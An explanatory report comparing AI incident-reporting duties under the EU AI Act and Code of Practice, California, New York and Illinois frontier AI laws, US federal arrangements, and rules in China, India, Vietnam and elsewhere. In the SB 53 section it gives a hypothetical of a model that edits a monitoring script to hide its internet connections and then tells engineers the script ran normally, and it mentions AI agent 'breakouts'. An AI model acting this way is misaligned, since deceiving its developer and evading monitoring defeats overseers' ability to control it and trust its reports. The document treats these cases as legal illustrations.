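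Suppose a company discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that intruders used its model to break into a hospital's network and block access to patient records for a week. If this counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the initial report is due by Saturday 6 March. If the company files on 5 March, updates are due by 2 April and 30 April. If it adopts the necessary measures on 14 May, the final report is due by 13 July. The five-day limit would still apply if a patient died, because each kind of harm has its own limit. If the hospital could never recover the records, the two-day limit might apply instead.

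Under Measure 9.4, signatories keep all relevant information for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. The Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for only six months. The longer period should make it easier to connect a new incident with an old one, if the company recognised the old one and kept its records.

### The Commission's template

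On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for reporting incidents involving these models. Its fields follow the information that Commitment 9 requires, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission said the template would make reporting consistent and transparent, as the news service MLex reported in *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025).

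In *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the law firm act legal says it would expect a field showing whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which suggests that the template lacks one. The omission is minor, but it could inconvenience the AI Office when it receives updates on the same incident every four weeks.

The firm also says the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code's recitals contain the same principle. This assurance should encourage companies to report borderline incidents, which they might otherwise keep quiet about for fear that a report would look like a confession. But it does not stop the AI Office from investigating what a company reports, and a recital in a voluntary code would not prevent a court from considering the same facts in a claim for damages. Companies may be more reassured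 by the Act's confidentiality rules, which the Code confirms apply to information sent to the AI Office.

### Is a cybersecurity breach a serious incident?

Article 3(49), which DLA Piper quotes, does not mention cybersecurity breaches, but the Code gives them a five-day deadline. The difference matters when a breach causes none of the four harms in the Act's definition.

If someone steals a model's weights but has not yet used them, Measure 9.3 appears to require a report within five days, even though nobody is hurt and all infrastructure keeps running. However, under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail over any competing interpretation of the same term. On that basis, the five-day limit would apply only to breaches that also lead to one of the four harms, so the company would not yet have to report the theft.

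Another problem is that the definition refers to an incident or malfunction of an "AI system". The Act distinguishes models from systems, and a stolen file of weights is hard to describe as a malfunctioning system. But reading the definition to exclude models would leave Article 55 with very little to cover. Recital 115 refers to cases in which "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident", so the legislators evidently thought that models could be involved in one.

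The main argument for including breaches is that doing so fits the purpose of the Act and the Code. Article 55(1)(d) requires providers to protect their models and the models' physical infrastructure, and the theft of a model is about the clearest sign that this protection has failed. Under the Code's recitals, signatories are also to interpret it in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. If a breach had to cause another listed harm before it counted, the separate category would do little more than shorten some deadlines. The Commission has accepted the Code as an adequate way to comply with the Act, which suggests the Commission is comfortable with the category.

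Still, a voluntary code cannot widen a statutory definition, so the narrower reading looks legally stronger, though a signatory would be wise to follow the broader one. Many breaches would qualify under either reading. An attack that exposes users' conversations may well breach data protection law, which protects a fundamental right, and a destructive attack could seriously harm property. The dispute mostly concerns quiet thefts of model weights, which outsiders are unlikely to discover unless the company reports them.

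### Does the duty cover unreleased models?

Whether the EU AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally is an open question, according to Pistillo (2025) in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release.

Companies have a good argument that the reporting duty does not cover unreleased models. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market. It also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point, as the privacy professionals' association IAPP explains in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A developer with an unreleased model could therefore argue that it is not yet a provider of that model.

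This argument weakens if the company later releases the model. Pistillo points out that the Act's duties on systemic risk can extend back to the development of a model that the Act covers. Commitment 9 likewise applies "along the entire model lifecycle". This works well enough for risk assessment but is hard to apply to a duty with a deadline. Suppose a model causes serious harm during testing in March and reaches the market in September. In March the company could not be certain that the Act would cover the model. Neither the Act nor the Code settles whether the report was due in March, falls due in September, or is not required at all.

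The best argument that the AI Act covers a model that never reaches customers relies on Recital 97. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model counts as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The exception for purely internal uses does not apply to models with systemic risk. A company that gives engineers in its Dublin office such a model as a coding assistant may therefore have placed it on the EU market, even if the model is unreleased. The argument is much weaker if only engineers in San Francisco use the model. It also depends heavily on a recital, which can help interpret the Act's articles but cannot create a duty that they don't contain.

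Accidents during testing are harder to bring under the Act than accidents during everyday internal use. On Pistillo's reading, internal use triggers the Act unless the model exists solely for scientific research and development, while research and testing before internal use arguably fall outside it. The Code's glossary would bring in some test incidents, because it treats different versions of a model, including ones with few or no safeguards, as the same model. An incident with an unprotected test version of a released model would therefore count as an incident with that model. A wholly new model undergoing its first dangerous-capability tests has no such link to a released model, yet it may be the company's most capable.

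### What signing the Code changes

Companies have the same duties under Article 55 whether or not they sign the Code, but signing gives them an easier way to show compliance. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission (2025) says that signatories will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance by other means.

Following the Code gives providers only partial protection. Under Article 55(2), they may rely on it until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Only compliance with such a standard creates a legal presumption that a provider has met its duties. In principle, the AI Office could therefore argue that a signatory delayed unduly in the circumstances, even if it reported within the Code's 15 days. The Office seems unlikely to do this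 often, since companies would then have little reason to sign.

The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 9. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes related commitments that companies also take on by signing this chapter, such as Commitment 8, which requires them to say who is responsible for managing systemic risk.

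A company that has not signed the Code must show that it complies with the Act by "alternative adequate means". The European Commission says such companies should submit reports on how they intend to do so. For serious incidents, a company would presumably have to describe how it detects them, how quickly it reports them and what its reports include. It could set itself a limit of 20 days instead of 15, but would have to explain why that is not undue delay. It could also use the Commission's template, which is meant to show compliance with both the Act and the Code. A non-signatory has more freedom to insist on the Act's narrower definition for cybersecurity breaches, because it never agreed to the Code's five-day limit.

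### Enforcement since August 2026

Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. For the first year the rules applied, it could not use its enforcement powers, so a company that failed to report risked little. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) had set out.

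Under Article 101, the Commission can also fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches its duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 directly covers a missed incident report, whereas the general list of fines for high-risk systems omits the incident-reporting duty in Article 73. A provider can also be liable for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information on request. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take into account any commitments the provider made in a code of practice.

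The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

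Mätzler also reports that the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. Through these channels, the Office may learn of an incident that the provider has not reported, including one that happened inside a laboratory, where no customer could have seen it. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the Act gives EU citizens no private right to sue, so the Office has to act on such information itself.

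## What do US state and federal rules require of frontier AI developers?

In the United States, the duty to report incidents involving the most capable AI models comes from state law. California's law has applied since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three cover only frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, and define a reportable event the same way. No federal law clearly requires such reports, and the White House wants to limit what the states can do.

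### Who California's law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to frontier developers, meaning anyone who has trained a frontier model or started a training run intended to produce one. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. That threshold is ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

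SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but it sets penalties only for large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's other duties also apply only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with no product yet would therefore have to report an incident, but would face no penalty under SB 53 for failing to do so.

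The duty applies whether or not the company has released the model. The state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident was associated with internal use. In the EU, it is still unsettled whether the reporting duty covers unreleased models.

### The four critical safety incidents

A developer must report a "critical safety incident", which SB 53 defines as any of these:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
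- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour and demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or committing a cyberattack or a serious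 crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information already public in much the same form.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of California's four categories of reportable incident require actual harm. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody is hurt, the developer does not have to report the theft to the state, although a company that has signed the EU's Code of Practice arguably has to report it within five days.

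If a user kills himself after a chatbot encouraged him to, the EU's definition of an incident may well cover the death. California's definition, in SB 53, would cover it only if the developer had lost control of the model. SB 53 does not define loss of control, but a chatbot that answers its user in the ordinary way probably doesn't meet that condition.

Sidhu and colleagues observe that only the deception category can make a developer report an event before anyone is harmed. Suppose an unreleased model is helping a company's engineers speed up their software tests. It edits a monitoring script to hide its own internet connections, then tells the engineers that the script ran normally. The model has deceived its developer and subverted its monitoring, and nobody had set up a test to provoke this. But the company must still decide whether the episode demonstrates a materially greater risk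 of a disaster on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The case for reporting is fairly good if earlier tests showed that the model could break into well-defended networks on its own, but weak if the model can do little beyond editing scripts.

Arnold and Llerena think this last condition is the hardest to meet, which is one reason they doubt that the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face was reportable. The category also covers only deception of the developer, so it excludes a model that deceives only customers or outside evaluators.

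### Deadlines and contents

Under California's SB 53, a developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. The law does not define discovery. The 15 days could start when the company learns what happened, or only when it concludes that the event counts as a critical safety incident. For an act of deception, the second reading could add weeks, because the company has to assess the risk before reaching that conclusion.

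If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. This might be the police or a public safety agency rather than the Office of Emergency Services. The 15-day rule is "subject to" the 24-hour rule, which leaves some doubt about whether a developer that has called the police must also file with the Office, so it is safest to do both.

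The state's form has to cover only four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a "short and plain statement" of what happened
- whether it was associated with internal use of the model

A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. SB 53 doesn't require developers to investigate the cause or send a final report, both of which the EU's Code requires of its signatories. The Office must review what developers send, but the law doesn't expressly let it demand more. Arnold and Llerena list details that officials would need and that such a report could leave out, including how secure the test environment was and how, and how quickly, the company detected the breach.

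Members of the public can use the same form, though the Office does not have to review their reports. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with models below the threshold.

### Who sees the reports, and what happens if a company doesn't file

Incident reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so journalists and researchers cannot use the Act to obtain them. The Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General may pass the reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

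From 1 January 2027, the Office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. So few companies train models of this size that any detailed description could identify the company involved. The summary may therefore contain little more than a count, which may be low. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no "breakout", meaning an AI agent escaping its intended environment, had clearly met the definition by the end of November 2026.

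A large frontier developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to recover the penalty. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum per violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue. In the EU, the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models is at least 3% of annual revenue.

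### Duties inside the company

SB 53 also requires each large frontier developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes, among other things, how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The framework must cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

A developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalty as one that fails to report. An internal escalation procedure can therefore become legally enforceable once a company publishes it, which gives lawyers a reason to keep the published version vague.

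Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets, a large developer must send the Office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The state could learn of a problem from these summaries long before it becomes a critical safety incident, but a company that makes no assessment doesn't have to send one. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments encourages companies to skip them or make them less rigorous, unless the law sets minimum requirements. The framework duty reduces that problem somewhat, since the company must publish how it assesses these risks.

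Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to raise concerns for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees can use it if they believe in good faith that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The company must give the employee who raised the concern monthly updates on its investigation and its response.

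At least once a quarter, the company must share these disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. If an employee raises a concern the day after a quarterly briefing, the directors might not hear of it for three months, by which time a 15-day reporting deadline could have long passed. A company that relies on this channel to catch incidents needs a separate rule for passing on urgent messages.

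The same employees can also report outside the channel to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. No frontier developer, large or small, may punish them for doing so or use a contract to stop them. If an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Engineers whose jobs do not involve these risks must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

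### New York and Illinois

An earlier version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* tied safety incidents to harms such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, according to Sidhu and colleagues. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. The final version uses California's definition of a critical safety incident and has much lower penalties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

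Illinois followed in July with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which uses the same definition and the same computing and revenue thresholds.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty starts | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time limit | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
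| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
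| First annual summary of incidents | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Anonymous channel for employees | Yes | No | Yes |

In all three states, only the Attorney General can sue for a missed report.

Incident reporting under Illinois's frontier AI safety law starts in 2027, along with the rest of the Act except its framework and audit requirements, which start on 1 January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reports in a sentence that opens with the 2028 date, which could suggest that they start then too.

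The event that starts a reporting deadline matters as much as the number of hours allowed. Suppose the model that tampered with its monitoring had shown a strong ability to attack networks in earlier tests. The engineers discover the tampering at 10 a.m. on Friday 5 March 2027. The company's risk team finishes its review at 10 a.m. on 12 March and concludes that the tampering was a critical safety incident.

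| | If the clock starts with the engineers' discovery | If it starts with the risk team's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Monday 8 March, 10 a.m. | Not an option if the facts already supported a reasonable belief |
| New York | Monday 8 March, 10 a.m. | Monday 15 March, 10 a.m. |
| California | Saturday 20 March | Saturday 27 March |

New York's deadline seems to run from the earlier of its two starting events, though a company might argue for the later one because the Act joins them with "or". Using the later event would make the reasonable-belief test pointless, and New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsor's account of the Act, describes a duty to report whenever a developer reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. A company subject to all three laws will probably work to the Illinois deadline, which here means writing its report over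 a weekend.

The RAISE Act also lets New York's office make rules and consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. The office could therefore expand the very short report without waiting for the legislature. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but its remit doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident.

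New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a statement that names people for the authorities to contact. This should save time after an incident. New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, though any widely used chatbot will meet that condition.

New York's law is weaker in other respects. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the final text has no whistleblower protections or third-party audits. Illinois's law has both, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the state is the first to require independent audits of frontier developers. The annual audit covers the section of the Illinois Act on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in a different section, so the auditor will examine it mainly through the commitments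 in the company's framework.

The states also differ on who else can see the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use. New York's office may send them to other government bodies. The California and Illinois laws expressly permit sharing incident reports but don't mention these summaries. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing because the summaries may be the most likely source of information relevant to national security, which is mainly a federal concern.

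Some state laws cover more ordinary harms. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk systems to report algorithmic discrimination to the state's Attorney General within 90 days of discovering it. Lawmakers postponed the Act in 2025, before it took effect, so a company should check the current text before planning around that duty.

### No general federal duty

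Fischer and Presta conclude that no federal law clearly requires companies to report AI breakouts. Federal rules require reports about some products that may contain AI, such as vehicles and medical devices, but those duties depend on the product rather than the model. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, doesn't require anyone to report a breach. It punishes intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to prove when an AI agent acted without instructions.

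The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, though developers can decline (Newsday, 2026). The vetting happens before release, but many incidents happen afterwards or during a company's own tests.

In August, a White House meeting with leading AI companies produced another voluntary framework. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the government had not published it and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. While the framework is private, the public and companies that weren't at the meeting can't learn from it which incidents the government expects to hear about.

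### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (whose AI business is xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits. Neither summary lists a commitment to report incidents to the government.

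Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord could still affect how companies handle incidents. An internal control might require engineers to report a problem to a safety team, and an external auditor might later find that they had not. But the information could stay within the company and its auditor.

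A White House task force oversees the work. It adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, its chairs and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the Accord's central goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews are in January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

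The control standards are the most obvious place to add a reporting commitment, but a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking the law. That could change, since Open Magazine reports that the White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding.

### Could Washington override the state laws?

The federal government has tried to discourage state AI laws through an executive order, without waiting for Congress. The order relies on Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding, according to IAPP. It can't repeal a state law. To block one, the Justice Department would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law, and a state can choose to keep its law and lose the funding. New York enacted the RAISE Act after the order, and Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026.

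Congress could displace the state laws much more directly by passing a federal law that overrides, or pre-empts, them. The White House has proposed this in its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, lists the framework as not enacted and says it would create no new regulatory bodies. The Office of Rep. Obernolte's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) is a discussion draft of a federal bill, dated June 2026, and has no legal effect. If Congress pre-empted the state reporting duties without creating a federal one, frontier developers would have no general duty to report incidents in the United States.

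All three states allow certain federal rules to replace their own reporting requirements. In California and New York, state agencies can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal text instead, though in New York it must still send the state copies of its federal reports. Illinois also requires the federal text to mandate equivalent independent audits.

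A guidance document is enough, so a nonbinding federal text could become enforceable this way. A developer that declares it will follow the text violates state law if it then fails to do so. The Accord, as Mascellino and Open Magazine describe it, would not qualify because it has no standards for reporting critical safety incidents. If the January control standards included some, a state agency might at least have to consider whether they qualify.

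California's SB 53 has another exception, which doesn't require Congress to act. The law does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body. If a defence contract prohibited a developer from disclosing incidents during the work, the developer could argue that it didn't have to report them to California. The New York and Illinois laws have no such exception.

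## Which other countries require AI incidents to be reported?

Outside the EU and the United States, few countries require AI companies to report serious incidents involving their systems. Vietnam does, under its AI law. China, India and Brazil have binding rules that cover some AI incidents, but those rules are about illegal content, network security or the use of AI in courts. In November 2026, Australia announced a reporting duty for frontier developers, but it has not yet passed a law to create it.

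### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

In the broadest survey so far, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (August 2026), Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues examined the EU and nineteen individual jurisdictions, from France and Japan to Kenya and Peru. They call these "middle powers" because none is home to a developer of frontier models, so the survey leaves out the United States and China. Vietnam isn't in the sample either.

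Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, the team searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' websites, using the same search terms everywhere. They kept the 101 texts that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that addressed risks specific to such systems. An AI model helped find and classify most of the relevant passages, a researcher checked each one against the original, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

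A "provision" in this survey is normally one section of one text. It counts as a provision on serious incident reporting if it calls for one party to notify another of harm that meets the OECD's definition of a serious incident, so a duty to report near misses doesn't count. Guidance, national strategies and unpassed bills can qualify as well as laws.

Ten of the twenty jurisdictions studied have no duty of their own to report serious AI incidents. Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have none at all, while France and Germany rely on EU law. The team made 105 records on serious incident reporting, of which 27 are operative provisions and 78 are confirmed absences, meaning that a completed search found nothing. There are more absences than jurisdictions, apparently because the researchers checked each text separately.

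The word "operative" is a little misleading, because it covers provisions "imposing or recommending some form of reporting duty". Schwab and colleagues don't say how many only recommend one. From their descriptions, five of the 27 are binding and in force: three in the EU AI Act, one in Brazil and one in India. The other 22 are recommendations, promises to set up a reporting channel later, clauses in a Brazilian bill and conditions for suppliers to the Japanese government.

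Two of the five provisions are EU rules on high-risk systems, which will very probably have no practical effect before December 2027. The other three are the EU's Article 55, which covers the most capable models, and the two provisions in Brazil and India.

The survey also checks whether each duty is complete enough to enforce, meaning that it specifies a recipient, a trigger, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Nineteen of the 27 provisions state no consequence. Only the two EU provisions on high-risk systems and the Brazilian provision state both a deadline and a consequence.

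These figures are based on written texts, and practice can differ. A Japanese expert told the team that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey", so a count of binding provisions probably understates how much reporting happens in a country like Japan.

### The main rules compared

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
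| China: generative AI measures | Providers of services to the public | Illegal content, or illegal use by a customer | None stated | The relevant authorities | In force since August 2023 |
| China: cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators | Cybersecurity incidents above a set severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Sector authority and police, or the provincial cyberspace administration | In force since November 2025 |
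| Vietnam: AI law | Developers, providers, deployers and users | Serious incident involving an AI system | None in the law itself | The competent authority | In force since March 2026 |
| South Korea: financial sector guidelines | Financial companies | AI incident that risks becoming systemic, or concern that one may occur | Immediately | Financial supervisor | Voluntary |
| India: cybersecurity directions | Companies, service providers and government bodies | Listed cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems | 6 hours | CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency | In force since 2022 |
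| India: intermediary rules | Online platforms and other intermediaries | Material involving an offence that another law makes reportable | None stated | The appropriate authority | In force since 2026 |
| Brazil: resolution on AI in the judiciary | Courts | Adverse event involving generative AI | 72 hours | Another public body | In force |
| Japan: procurement guideline | Government bodies and their suppliers | AI incident in government use | None fixed | Another government body | Guideline, with no force of law |
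| Australia: planned standards | Frontier developers | Not yet defined | "Rapidly" | The government | Announced, no law yet |

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities. If a customer is using the service for illegal activity, the provider must restrict or end the service, keep records and report that too.

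China's reporting duty depends on whether content or activity is illegal, so it is wider in some ways and narrower in others than a duty based on harm. Chinese law bans content that incites people to subvert state power, so a provider may have to report political text that few other countries would treat as an AI incident. But if a chatbot recommends a fatal dose of a legal medicine, its answer may not be illegal, and the provider may not have to report it. The measures also cover only services offered to the public, so they exclude accidents with internal test models.

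The national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents cover harm to networks and data from software defects as well as from attacks, though they aren't specific to AI. If an AI agent mistakenly deletes a bank's customer database and the damage is serious enough, the bank must report it within hours, just as it would if a human administrator had done it. One threshold for reporting is a leak of personal information about more than a million people. After dealing with the incident, the operator has 30 days to submit an account of the cause and the lessons.

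China also plans for larger emergencies. According to Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, it was the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at national level. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and national guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. The guide for generative AI services, which comes from a standards committee, is not law. It can help a company judge how serious an incident is, but the binding measures impose the duty to report.

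### Vietnam and South Korea

Vietnam passed its Law on Artificial Intelligence in December 2025. When a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must act urgently to fix, suspend or withdraw the system and must notify the competent authority. Deployers and users must record the incident and report it promptly.

This spreads the duty more widely than the EU AI Act, which puts it mainly on the provider. It should reduce the risk that an incident goes unreported because each company assumes another has reported it, though it may produce several reports of the same incident. The law leaves the details to government regulations. Systems already in use when the law took effect generally have until March 2027 to comply, or until September 2027 in health, education and finance.

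South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop very large models to run a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents, among other duties. These duties apply only if a model's training took at least 10²⁶ operations and the model also meets tests of how advanced it is and how severe its risks are. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ operations, so a model between the two thresholds has extra duties in the EU but none of these in South Korea.

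But Schwab and colleagues found that neither the Act nor its enforcement decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. Korean developers must be ready to respond to incidents but need not report each one to the government. This may change, since a draft notice for developers above the computing threshold was out for consultation in summer 2026.

The only Korean reporting provision in the survey is in the financial supervisor's guidelines. The supervisor asks financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident could escalate into a risk to the wider system, or if they are concerned that one may occur. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer judges whether a near miss is important enough to report. The Korean guidelines are therefore unusually demanding about near misses, but companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

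### India

In April 2022, CERT-In issued a rule under India's Information Technology Act that requires organisations to report certain incidents within six hours of noticing them or hearing about them from someone else. The reportable incidents, listed in the annex, include attacks and suspicious activity affecting systems related to AI and machine learning.

India's six-hour deadline is very short by the standards of AI law, but it applies to a list of security incidents. If an AI system at a Delhi hospital suggested a fatal drug dose, without any attack or data leak, the six-hour rule probably wouldn't apply. Vietnam's law very likely would apply to the same death in Hanoi.

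*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes the same gap in India's telecommunications industry. India's telecoms, cybersecurity and data protection rules deal with security failures and data breaches. An AI system that slowly degrades a network's performance, or serves some customers worse than others, can do real damage without triggering any of these rules.

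Schwab and colleagues call such duties "borrowed" because the AI rule uses an existing reporting channel. This helps because the regulator already has powers over the companies, and they know where to send a report. But the events that trigger a report stay the same unless someone changes them. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority adapted its channel through guidance that tells financial companies to file a report if a suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. CERT-In's newer guidelines likewise name AI-assisted exploitation of software flaws among the events covered by the six-hour duty.

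According to the survey, India's 2026 rules for online intermediaries contain the only binding reporting duty on private actors outside the EU. A platform must report material involving certain offences or lose its legal protection from liability for what users post. The duty applies only if another statute already makes the offence reportable, so it adds little for most AI failures. The survey doesn't count the six-hour rule in the CERT-In guidelines as a second binding duty because it treats those guidelines as non-binding.

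India's 2025 AI governance guidelines propose a national incident database to which organisations could report without fear of penalties. A committee of the Reserve Bank of India similarly recommends a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to disclosure by financial companies. The survey found no other jurisdiction that deliberately omits penalties. Omitting them makes sense if the aim is to learn from incidents, but it is less useful when a company doesn't want to report.

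### Brazil and Japan

In Brazil, only courts have a binding duty to report AI incidents. A 2025 resolution of the National Council of Justice, which governs the judiciary, requires them to report adverse events involving generative AI within 72 hours and allows the Council to order corrective action. The rule might well apply if a court's drafting tool invents a precedent and a judge relies on it, but the company that built the tool would not have to report the incident.

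Brazil's general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, would extend reporting to providers. It has been before the legislature for more than three years, and its article on incidents leaves the deadline to an authority that has not yet set one. Three of Brazil's four reporting provisions are in this bill, so the survey's totals make the country look more active than it is.

The survey lists no binding law for Japan. The two Japanese reporting provisions it includes are in a 2026 guideline on how the government buys and uses generative AI. One asks public bodies to report incidents to another part of the government, and the other applies to their suppliers. A supplier that wants government work has good reason to comply, but the guideline doesn't cover incidents involving private customers.

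Schwab and colleagues observe that when one public body reports to another, nobody outside the government can hold anyone to account. This is a fair criticism of both countries' rules, although internal records still help prevent repeat incidents.

### The United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general duty for AI companies to report incidents. The survey found 44 British provisions on general-purpose AI, the second-highest total outside the EU. The only operative one on incident reporting comes from a document on how to evaluate safeguards against misuse, and it asks companies to have reporting procedures but not to report incidents.

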